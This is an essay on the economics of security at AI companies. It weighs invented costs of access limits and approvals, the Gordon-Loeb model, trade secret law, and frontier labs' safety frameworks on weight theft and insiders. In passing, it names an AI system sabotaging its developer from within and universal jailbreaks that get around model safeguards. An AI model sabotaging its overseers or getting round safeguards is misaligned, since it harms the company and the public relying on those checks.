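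There is better evidence for the danger itself. Wellerstein, drawing on the historian Peter Galison, reports that as little as 350 grams of half-enriched uranium in water could be dangerous without a material to absorb the neutrons. A count of lost hours at the plant would have included the failed measurements but not the risk of an accident. An AI company could make a similar mistake if one team trained a model on data that another team knew to be faulty.

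General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later argued the opposite, that compartments also made the work more efficient because people kept to their own tasks. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) emphasises that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. The two views may fit different kinds of work. A factory worker can often follow a tested procedure without knowing its purpose, but designers need to know what their colleagues have tried. AI research is mostly closer to design. Openness at Los Alamos also harmed security, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a friend of Feynman's, was passing the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union.

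### Staff who leave or never join

A company can also lose people because of its secrecy. Wellerstein quotes a 1959 interview in which Feynman said that he did no secret work "out of choice". He wanted to find out how the world works, which he did not consider secret, and he thought citizens could not judge what they were not allowed to know. One scientist's preference doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that a secretive employer may lose candidates who never apply and so never appear in its records.

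Departures are easier to count, but it is hard to tell how many are due to security rules. At least two OpenAI employees reportedly left partly over limits on publishing economic research, but people who resign usually have other reasons too, and some won't tell their employer the real one. If strict rules caused ten more researchers a year to leave the example lab, and the lab lost half a year of one person's work with each departure, it would lose $5 million a year. These figures are invented. The loss would be much larger if the ten were among the lab's best scientists.

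### What approvals cost the example lab

No AI company appears to have published how much researcher time or computing it loses to security, so every assumption in the example lab's estimate is invented.

Each of its 1,000 researchers makes two approval requests a week for 48 weeks a year. A request takes 50 minutes of combined time: 15 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for a colleague to review it, and 20 minutes for both to get back to their own work. The yearly cost is:

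1. 1,000 researchers × 2 requests × 48 weeks = 96,000 requests.
2. 96,000 requests × 50 minutes = 80,000 hours.
3. 80,000 hours × $500 = $40 million.

The lab's researchers together work 2 million hours a year, so approvals take up 4 percent of their time, or two working weeks per person. The system logs would show little of this time, since they record when someone submits a request and when someone else approves it, but not the 20 minutes that follow.

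The lab could also value the loss at 4 percent of everything it spends on research. Payroll and computing together cost $6 billion a year, so the loss would be $240 million. That figure already includes the $40 million of researchers' time, so adding the two would count that time twice.

| Combined time per request (invented) | Share of working time | Valued at payroll | Valued at payroll plus computing |
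|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.8% | $8 million | $48 million |
| 50 minutes | 4% | $40 million | $240 million |
| 2 hours | 9.6% | $96 million | $576 million |

The larger figure is right if computing is of little use without researchers' time. Suppose every experiment needs a fixed amount of both. With 4 percent less time, researchers run 4 percent fewer experiments, and 4 percent of the chips sit idle or do work that hardly matters. The larger figure is also right if approvals delay the whole research programme, because the lab then gets only 96 percent of a year's progress for a full year's spending.

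The smaller figure is closer to the truth if the lab can partly make up for lost time with computing, such as by running more variations of an experiment automatically. Economists often describe this trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each input a weight. If the lab has balanced its spending well, the weights match the inputs' shares of its budget, one-sixth for researchers and five-sixths for computing. A 4 percent cut in researchers' time then lowers output by 1 − 0.96^(1/6), or about 0.7 percent. That is $41 million out of $6 billion, almost the same as the cost of the time alone.

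Both figures value research at what it costs. The true loss is higher if the lab expects its research to earn more than that, and lower if researchers take the 50 minutes from less useful work, such as meetings. If they make up the time in the evening, the lab's output hardly falls at first, but more of them may eventually leave.

The lab can tell which figure is closer by checking the queue for its chips. If experiments that are ready to run usually wait days for chips, losing a few hours of researchers' time will leave few chips idle, and the cost is nearer $40 million. If chips often sit idle until someone prepares or approves the next experiment, the cost is nearer $240 million.

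## Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost

A security measure is worth adopting if it saves a company more than it costs, counting the effects on both sides:

fall in expected loss + value in court > direct spending + productivity cost

A measure reduces the expected loss if it makes a leak less likely or less damaging. Its value in court is the extra money the company can expect to recover from a thief because it took the measure.

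Precautions help an owner in court in two ways, according to Posner (1991) in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*. They make it less likely that a competitor got the secret lawfully, which helps the owner prove theft. They also show that the owner thought the secret worth protecting. However, the Sedona Conference warns that some courts may dismiss confidentiality agreements and general cybersecurity as normal business practice, so these precautions may not be enough.

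The first precautions usually add the most value in court. The figures below are invented. Suppose the example lab has a 39 percent yearly chance of a leak that would cost $430 million. If confidentiality agreements raised its chance of winning a lawsuit from zero to 10 percent, they would be worth about $17 million a year. If a strict access list then cut the yearly chance of a leak to 9.5 percent and raised the chance of winning to 15 percent, the better odds in court would add only about $2 million a year. For most of the expensive measures, the decision therefore depends on the other three terms.

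### Limiting who knows the training method

Suppose the example lab reduces access to its secret method from all 1,000 researchers to 200. Using the invented figures from earlier, the expected loss falls from $169 million to $41 million a year, a saving of $128 million.

The restriction also reduces research output. If the lab values lost output at payroll alone, each percent lost costs $10 million, and the restriction breaks even at a 12.8 percent loss. Including computing raises the cost of each percent to $60 million and lowers the break-even loss to 2.1 percent. If the lab expected to lose 5 percent of its output, it would adopt the restriction when counting only payroll and reject it when counting computing as well.

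These figures compare the restriction with doing nothing, which can make a poor choice look good. The lab should instead compare each measure with the next best one. The table adds other possible limits and values lost output at the cost of payroll plus computing.

| People with access | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Output lost (invented) | Productivity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
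| 1,000 | 39% | $169 million | None | $0 | $169 million |
| 500 | 22% | $95 million | 1% | $60 million | $155 million |
| 200 | 9.5% | $41 million | 2% | $120 million | $161 million |
| 50 | 2.5% | $11 million | 4% | $240 million | $251 million |

Limiting access to 200 people leaves the lab $8 million better off than having no limit. But tightening the limit from 500 people to 200 costs another $60 million and saves only $54 million, so the lab does best with a limit of 500.

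### Requiring approval for access to the weights

Suppose, again with invented figures, that requiring a second person's approval lowers the yearly chance that someone steals the lab's weights from 4 percent to 1 percent. With $2 billion at stake, this reduces the expected loss by $60 million a year. The approvals cost the lab $40 million a year if only researchers' time is counted, which is less than the saving, but $240 million if computing is lost in proportion, which is much more.

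If the lab considered both costs equally likely, the average cost would be $140 million and it would reject the measure. If it first found out which cost was right, it would adopt the measure half the time and gain $20 million a year when it did. Finding out is therefore worth $10 million a year on average, and the lab can do it cheaply by checking how long experiments wait for chips.

A narrower rule might avoid the problem. The cost estimate assumes that all 1,000 researchers make two requests a week. If only 100 of them needed access to the weights, approvals would cost $4 million or $24 million, and the measure would pay for itself under either valuation.

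### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known model of security spending covers the case where a company can choose any amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, looked for the spending that maximises

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security.
- z is the extra spending on security, in dollars.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.
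- L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack takes place.

The expression in brackets is how much the spending reduces the attacker's chance of success. Multiplying it by L gives the benefit, and subtracting z gives the net benefit. The expected loss with no extra security is vL.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. A company should then keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

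To find out how much that would be, they examined two families of functions for S:

1. S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α is greater than 0 and β is at least 1
2. S = v^(αz + 1), where α is greater than 0

In both families, a higher α means that each dollar achieves more, and β has the same effect in the first.

The first family is easy to apply to the example lab's method, which has an expected loss of $169 million. If β is 1 and spending $50 million would halve the chance of a leak (invented figures), α is 0.02 per million dollars. The best amount to spend, in millions of dollars, is then

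z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α = (√(0.02 × 169) − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 42

Spending $42 million lowers the expected loss to $92 million, for a total cost of $134 million. If it took more than $169 million to halve the risk, the lab should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

In the second family, very vulnerable information is expensive to protect. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, spending 1/α dollars lowers it to 25 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the same spending lowers it only to 81 percent. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, protection is worth buying only if v, the chance of success before any spending, is between about 10 and 70 percent. They illustrate the upper end with a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. If the news could leak from many sources, even modest secrecy may cost too much.

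Gordon and Loeb proved that for both families, the best amount to spend is always less than vL/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. The best amount is often much lower. In the first family with β equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 percent.

For the lab's method, 37 percent of the expected loss is $62 million. That amount has to cover lost productivity as well as direct spending. If the lab values its output at what it spends on payroll and computing, losing 1 percent of that output would use up almost all of the $62 million.

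### When the 37 percent limit fails

The limit depends on how quickly spending reduces risk, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Even so, later writers have often treated it as a general rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents and concludes that a company spending more than a third of the expected harm is over-insuring.

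Gordon and Loeb's result doesn't hold in every case. Willemson recounts in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, which drop some of the original assumptions. In one of them, the first dollars spent achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and the last achieve little again. A security system that works only once most of it is in place would behave like this.

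Willemson then found a counterexample that keeps Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. He started from the function

S = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending below b, the amount that removes the risk completely. He then showed how to alter its far end so that it meets the original assumptions without changing the best amount to spend. With k just above 2, that amount can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss. With k closer to 1, which required him to relax a condition on the function's smoothness, it can approach 100 percent.

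Suppose the example lab could make its method completely safe for $169 million and that k is 2. It should spend half that amount, about $85 million, which would cut the chance of a leak by three-quarters and reduce the expected loss to $42 million. The total cost would be $127 million, compared with $169 million if it did nothing. The 37 percent rule would have limited its spending to $62 million.

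In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) cite proofs by Baryshnikov and Lelarge that the limit does hold if S is log-convex in z. Log-convex means that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. In Willemson's example, that percentage rises as spending approaches b. The same can happen when a company isolates a network, since cutting the last outside connection may remove most of the remaining risk. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and a colleague accept that the limit can fail when such conditions do not hold.

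Fixed costs can also push the best total above 37 percent of the expected loss, because the original proof assumes that a company can add security in small amounts. If the lab could only choose between giving access to 1,000 people and giving it to 200, it should give up $100 million of output to save $128 million, even though the $100 million is 59 percent of the expected loss. A company shouldn't reject a measure just because it costs more than 37 percent of the expected loss.

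### Losses a company may not survive

A 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $20 million. A company that could not survive losing $2 billion should be willing to pay more than $20 million to avoid that risk. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model for this reason.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives a formula that allows for the company's attitude to risk:

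EU = (1 − p(x)) U(W − x − y) + p(x) U(W − x − y − L(y))

Here x is spending on defence, y is spending on recovery, and p(x) is the chance of a breach. W is the company's starting wealth, and L(y) is the loss that remains after the recovery spending. The function U measures how much the company values each level of wealth. The company chooses x and y to maximize its expected utility, EU.

Suppose the example lab has $2.5 billion, spends nothing on recovery, and that U is the logarithm of wealth, so losing half its money is equally bad however much it starts with. The lab would then pay up to about $113 million a year to reduce the chance of losing $2 billion from 4 percent to 1 percent, although the reduction lowers its expected loss by $60 million a year. If the lab had $10 billion, it would pay up to about $67 million. These figures are again invented, but they show that the adjustment matters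 mainly when a loss would take most of a company's wealth.

The average size of a loss can also mislead. If nine thefts in ten cost $500 million and the tenth costs $15.5 billion, the average is $2 billion, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the rare case. A loss exceedance curve shows this better because it gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed each amount. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) suggests building such a curve by simulating many years of losses, but warns that the log-normal distribution, a common choice for modeling the size of cyber losses, understates the most extreme ones.

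### Attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt to security measures. Bono (2026) points out in *The Adversarial Discount* that good detection gives attackers a reason to invest in evasion, and he expects AI to make evasion much cheaper. If approval first cut the yearly chance of theft from 4 percent to 1 percent, but attackers then found ways around it and the chance rose to 2 percent, the example lab's saving would fall from $60 million to $40 million. The measure would then break even only at the lower estimate of its cost.

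A company may need to spend more, rather than less, when attackers adapt. In Bono's model, adaptation raises the best level of spending above the level in Gordon and Loeb's model, because the company has to make up for the protection it loses.

Good defences may also persuade an attacker to give up. In Ebel and Mitra's model, an attacker gains G from a success, pays c for each attempt, and succeeds with probability s each time. Attacking is not worthwhile at all if s is at or below

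1 − e^(−c/G)

If an attempt costs $10 million and success is worth $500 million (invented figures), this threshold is about a 2 percent chance of success. Above it, the attacker keeps trying until another attempt is no longer worth the cost. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8% | 76% |
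| 4% | 51% |
| 2% | 1% |
| 1.9% | 0%, because the attacker does not try |

Lowering the chance per attempt from 8 to 4 percent reduces the company's risk by about a third, but lowering it further to 2 percent removes nearly all of the remaining risk. A company may therefore have good reason either to spend enough to deter an attacker or to spend much less. Ebel and Mitra find that a defender facing such an attacker should generally spend substantially more than it would under Gordon and Loeb's model.

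This calculation assumes an attacker who cares only about money and knows the odds. A state that wants a model for military use may value success at far more than $500 million. If it valued success at $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent, which security measures may not be able to achieve.

### Overlapping measures and slow ones

A company can also overstate its savings if it values each measure separately. At the example lab, approval cuts the chance of losing the weights from 4 percent to 1 percent and saves $60 million. An egress limit that halved the risk would save $40 million on its own, so the two measures appear to save $100 million together, although the whole expected loss is $80 million. If the measures work independently, the limit adds just $10 million once approval is in place, because it halves a risk of 1 percent instead of 4. The lab should therefore recalculate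 the value of each remaining measure whenever it adopts one.

Other measures, such as an egress limit and monitoring, are worth more together. The lab should evaluate such a pair as one measure.

When a measure takes years to build, the lab has to judge it by the risk it expects when the measure starts to work. In an invented example, a secure building takes three years to finish, costs $100 million a year and would prevent nearly every theft of the weights. At today's 4 percent risk, it would save at most $80 million a year, so the lab would reject it. But if the risk grew by half each year, it would reach 13.5 percent by the time the building was ready, and the expected loss would be $270 million a year.

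*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes protective effort that wears off from durable prevention. Monitoring is mostly the first kind, because it stops working when people stop doing it, while a well-designed building protects for years. If attackers' abilities keep growing, a company has to consider both whether its defences are good enough today and how fast those abilities are growing. The paper describes estimating that rate as an open problem.

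### Harm to people outside the company

The rule so far counts only the company's own costs and benefits. Suppose a theft of the lab's weights would also do $8 billion of damage to other people (an invented figure). Approval that lowers the yearly chance of theft by 3 percentage points would then save $300 million in total, more than even the higher estimate of its cost. The lab would reject the measure at that cost because it receives only $60 million of the benefit, even though society would be better off with it. To get the lab to adopt it, a government could require it, help pay for it, or make the lab liable for the damage.

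Private companies can also spend too much. Bono argues that if attackers choose the most attractive target, part of each company's spending only diverts them to another company. He also argues that companies spend too little on sharing information about attacks, because much of the benefit goes to others. He presents this as a conjecture that extends his model. The argument applies better to criminals who would accept any valuable data than to a state that wants one particular AI model.

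### Testing the assumptions

Most of the probabilities in these calculations are guesses. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that the spending these models recommend depends on assumptions rather than measurements, and advises users to test how the answer changes with those assumptions, which is called sensitivity analysis.

The table shows how much the example lab would save each year by limiting its method to 200 people, for different values of the two least certain inputs. The columns use the invented losses calculated earlier for each shelf life.

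| Yearly chance that one person leaks (invented) | 1 month ($14 million per leak) | 3 months ($154 million) | 6 months ($430 million) | 12 months ($1.02 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $0.5 million | $6 million | $17 million | $40 million |
| 0.05% | $4 million | $46 million | $128 million | $304 million |
| 0.5% | $5 million | $55 million | $155 million | $368 million |

To use the table, the lab estimates what the restriction would cost. If it expects to lose 1 percent of its output, worth $60 million with computing included, the restriction pays for itself in four of the 12 cases. If it values the lost output at $10 million, the restriction pays for itself in eight.

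The lab then rules out the cases it finds implausible. If the measure is worth its cost in all of the remaining cases, or in none of them, the lab can decide without refining its estimates. Otherwise, it should find out which input changes the answer. With a one-month shelf life, the restriction is a bad idea in every row, so the lab has no reason to study how often its researchers leak. With a six-month shelf life and a $60 million cost, the decision depends heavily on the chance that each researcher leaks.

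Calculating the break-even chance of a leak makes the decision easier. With a six-month shelf life, the $60 million restriction is worth adopting if each person's chance of leaking is above about 0.02 percent a year, or 1 in 5,000. Both 0.05 and 0.1 percent are above that threshold, so the lab doesn't have to decide which is closer to the true figure.

The restriction would also no longer be worth $60 million if each person's chance of leaking were above about 1 percent a year, because at least one of the 200 people who still had access would probably leak the method anyway. The lab would have to limit access much further or accept the leak. This resembles Gordon and Loeb's second family, where protection is most worthwhile when vulnerability is moderate.

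A table can vary only two inputs at a time, but several may be wrong together. The lab could also calculate a pessimistic case and an optimistic one, each with a consistent set of assumptions. A pessimistic case for the method might assume that more people leak it, that rivals would take longer to find it independently, and that the thief can use it immediately.

### How the law reduces the need for guards

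Economists and legal scholars have asked why the law protects trade secrets at all, since owners can guard them. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that one reason is that companies in some industries would otherwise invest too much in secrecy. Legal protection substitutes for some of the physical barriers and restrictive contracts they would use without it.

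Lemley discusses a case in which a competitor's photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building. They broke no law by flying there or taking pictures, but the court held that they had misappropriated DuPont's secrets. If the court had allowed this kind of photography, chemical companies would have had reason to hide every building site from the air, at great expense and with no benefit to production.

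Lemley concludes that trade secret law encourages companies to share information. A company is more willing to show a supplier a drawing or tell its staff how a process works if it can sue a supplier or former employee who misuses the information. For an AI company, the equivalent benefit is that more researchers can see and improve a training method.

In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) tried to explain the law in terms of costs and benefits. They describe the law as giving the owner a remedy if somebody breaks a contract, but not if the secret leaks by accident or a competitor reverse engineers it. This division makes economic sense if owners can prevent many accidents cheaply but guarding against every employee who might break a promise would be expensive and would slow down the honest ones.

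Chiang (2025), in *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law*, goes further and argues that the law's main economic purpose is to discourage inefficient self-protection. He says the usual theory, that the law exists to encourage invention, does not explain why an owner must keep taking precautions after making the invention. Besen and Raskind (1991) were less confident than Friedman and colleagues that intellectual property law is efficient, and called for more empirical evidence.

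The more the example lab expects to recover from a thief in court, the less it saves by limiting access to its method. Limiting access saves $128 million if the lab never recovers anything. If it could expect to recover half of its losses, the saving would fall to $64 million, and the lab would have less reason to restrict its researchers. With the 10 percent chance of recovery assumed earlier, the saving is still about $115 million, so the law replaces very little of the lab's own protection.

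The law can probably replace security measures more effectively against former employees and domestic competitors than against foreign intelligence services, which courts can rarely reach.

### Guarding lightly, patenting or publishing

A company doesn't have to guard every secret closely. WIPO accepts that a business may rationally relax its protection of a trade secret without seeking any other kind, because secrecy is useful only while it gives the business an advantage. Relaxing protection suits methods that rivals will soon find anyway. If the example lab's method had a one-month shelf life, limiting access to 200 people would save the lab between $0.5 million and $5 million a year in the invented cases above. Losing even 0.1 percent of the lab's output would cost more, at $6 million with computing included.

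A company that guards a method lightly still takes some precautions. Confidentiality agreements and ordinary logins cost little and help the company keep its right to sue. They also let it tighten access later if the method turns out to be more valuable than expected.

A patent, unlike secrecy, lets its owner stop a competitor who discovers the same method independently, but the owner has to publish the method in return. Patents suit inventions that others can easily work out from the product. Lemley calls these inventions self-disclosing and gives the wheel and the paper clip as examples.

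Few training methods are good candidates for a patent. Most are invisible in the finished model, so the owner would have trouble noticing that a rival was using the patented method on its own servers. Examining a patent application also often takes longer than a training method stays valuable. In the US, the Supreme Court's ban on patenting abstract ideas has made software much harder to patent. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) cites the view that only trade secret law now reliably protects algorithms. A patent is more promising for hardware that competitors can buy and take apart, such as a cooling system for AI chips.

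Publishing a method gives up the secret, but it may attract researchers who want credit for their work and let outsiders find mistakes or suggest improvements. It also makes it harder for a competitor to patent the same method later and demand payment for its use.

The cost of publishing falls with time, as rivals become more likely to have found the method themselves. Suppose that rivals need two months to apply a published method, just as a thief would, and that the lab decides today when it will publish. With the invented six-month shelf life, the expected cost is:

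| When the lab publishes | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Immediately | $430 million |
| After 6 months | $158 million |
| After 1 year | $58 million |
| After 2 years | $8 million |

The lab could do better by waiting for evidence that its main rivals already have the method, such as a publication by one of them. It would then lose little by publishing its own version.

What an AI company publishes may matter more to the public than to the company. Buccafusco and colleagues point out that firms can use trade secrecy to hide harmful conduct, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a secret is harmful until someone reveals it. They doubt that any general legal test could separate good secrets from bad ones, and favour limits on secrecy designed for particular settings. But publication can also do harm, for instance if it reveals a training method that makes dangerous models easier to build.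 The company may have to keep such a method secret even after the method stops making money.

A company that is unsure whether to publish a method can start by keeping it secret, because it can publish later but cannot withdraw what it has published. While it waits, however, a rival may publish first and get the credit, or patent the method.

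## How much slowdown AI companies accept

AI companies rarely publish what security costs them, but the leading ones publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they expect from their models and the precautions they plan. These frameworks give some idea of which attackers a company aims to stop. They are an incomplete guide to how the company protects its trade secrets, because they cover catastrophic harm to the public and leave out most commercial losses.

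### What the frameworks promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptably low (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes the old approach as a set of if-then rules. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the model's weights.

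Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table gives the security parts of the July 2026 update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its 2025 protections (ASL-3) | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
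| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, for a wider range of uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive |

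In the last case, Anthropic wants developers to show that even attackers backed by top-tier states would not become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. SL4 may not be enough, since only SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. However, Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest attackers who remain outside a credible safety regime.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused to build its defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic also changed its policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

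The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that by Anthropic's own account, anything less than the industry-wide recommendations must be insufficient. He reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. Anthropic does make one promise that partly answers this objection. If it builds a model that can automate research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

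OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for highly capable models, such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits, but does not adopt RAND's security levels. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

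The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind cautioned that strong security at one company is worth much less to society if other companies do not match it.

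### Which insiders count

On 14 May 2025, about a week before its ASL-3 protections took effect, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers those protections had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider under a state's control. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

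Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change on the forum LessWrong. He argued that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company unable to stop such employees could stop criminal hackers, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

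Anthropic had given its reasons in the policy's changelog. It worried that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards, and it considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. The other danger at this level, an AI system that sabotages the company from within, does not require theft. Greenblatt disagreed because someone might steal a model for another reason, and the model could then spread widely.

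Anthropic's argument is about harm to the public. An engineer who sold the weights to a single competitor might add little to the danger of a biological attack but still cost the company a great deal of revenue. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to guard against insiders even if its safety standard leaves them out.

Anthropic has since tightened its internal controls. Its 2026 policy includes plans to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees. The July update also restricts access to its full risk reports, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. These reports previously went to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

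### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is the best public example of a company slowing its own research to protect its secrets. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the decision.

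Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its training methods. It is replacing outside software with its own, which removes a route for attackers, but the new software may contain flaws that years of wide use would have exposed.

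Anthropic has not published what any of this cost. At the example lab's invented salaries, moving 100 people would divert $100 million a year from other work. Six weeks is also a long time in this industry. If the effective computing behind leading models grows 15-fold a year, as the earlier figures from RAND's study of training methods imply, it grows about 1.4-fold in six weeks. Amodei said that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it to a six-week delay.

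Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of research to the delay, because its chips and staff could do other work in the meantime. It also kept releasing commercial products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released two models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post also argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

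Anthropic's stock market filing in October gives some independent reason to believe this, since it told prospective investors about what was probably the same delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company put off pre-training for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property, and that it warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

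Anthropic has accepted other delays for different reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back new models until it could improve its defences against misuse, and limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Those delays are evidence that it will give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence of how much slowdown it would accept to protect a trade secret.

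### The dispute over stopping the strongest states

Nobody has shown that a company can keep out the most capable states and still do leading AI research. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "security doomers" for people who think such protection is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he takes their case seriously but rejects part of it.

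Past attacks support the sceptics. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to sabotage a heavily guarded Iranian uranium plant, reportedly at a cost of about $1 billion. Attackers can also try many routes and need only one to work.

They also argue that extreme security could destroy the advantage it is supposed to protect. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the researchers US companies depend on, and others might leave for a competitor with looser rules. Safety research would also slow, because much of it consists of testing the newest models in many ways, which requires broad access.

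Brundage considers a 50 percent slowdown commercially untenable. A company that works at half speed falls another six months behind each year, so it would lose a three-month lead in six months. With a 10 percent slowdown, the same lead would last two and a half years if nothing else changed, though a theft could end it much sooner.

Brundage would protect less but protect it very well, concentrating on model weights. He suspects that guarding most training methods would be too burdensome. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which companies routinely protect even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

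The comparison only partly supports Brundage's case. A private key is small and performs one narrow task, so its owner can lock it inside a special device, whereas a leading model has to run on many chips and produce long answers. But for Brundage's purposes, a company only has to make stealing the model much more expensive than building a similar one, which becomes easier as the cost of building one falls.

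*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* has the more ambitious goal of getting companies ready to switch to SL5 within months. The SL5 Task Force thinks that without a special effort, AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5.

Preparing early can save money because a company pays for buildings and suitable hardware now but delays the much larger productivity cost until it needs the protection. Suppose the example lab could prepare for three years at $50 million a year. Operating at SL5 would cost it 10 percent of its output, or $600 million a year including computing. If the threat became severe, SL5 would prevent $1 billion of expected losses a year, for a net gain of $400 million. These figures are all invented.

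Preparation would let the lab switch to SL5 in six months instead of three years. Without it, the lab would lose two and a half years of that net gain, or $1 billion. Preparation costs $150 million in total, so it is worthwhile if the lab sees more than a 15 percent chance that the threat will become severe at the end of those three years. Operating at SL5 during the preparation period would cost $1.8 billion in lost output, even if the threat never became severe.

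Some people would accept a much larger slowdown once models can automate research. A thief could then use a stolen model to do research as well as use it as a product. If the model could do the work of the example lab's 1,000 researchers, it would replace $1 billion a year in salaries, before the cost of running it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both make their strictest security recommendations for models at about this level of capability, though they recommend SL4.

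The experts in RAND's study of training methods mostly agreed that strong security was needed and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost in a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to the companies, because it depends on the secret and on who is likely to want it. The experts' agreement that security is expensive is weaker evidence than their agreement about the threat, because only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research.

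### Why rivals guard less than they would like

Competition can lead companies to choose weaker security than they would all prefer. Suppose the example lab has one rival of the same size, and each can guard its secrets lightly or strictly. In this example, whose figures are all invented, strict security would prevent $150 million a year of a company's own losses from theft but cost it $100 million in research output. If only one company is strict, its products fall behind, and $200 million of yearly profit moves to the other.

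The table gives each company's yearly gain or loss compared with the case where both guard lightly.

| | Rival guards strictly | Rival guards lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab guards strictly** | Lab +$50 million, rival +$50 million | Lab −$150 million, rival +$200 million |
| **Lab guards lightly** | Lab +$200 million, rival −$150 million | No change for either |

If the rival has strict security, the lab gains $200 million with light security but only $50 million with strict security. If the rival has light security, the lab loses $150 million by being strict. Light security is better for the lab either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore end up with light security, although each would be $50 million a year better off if both were strict.

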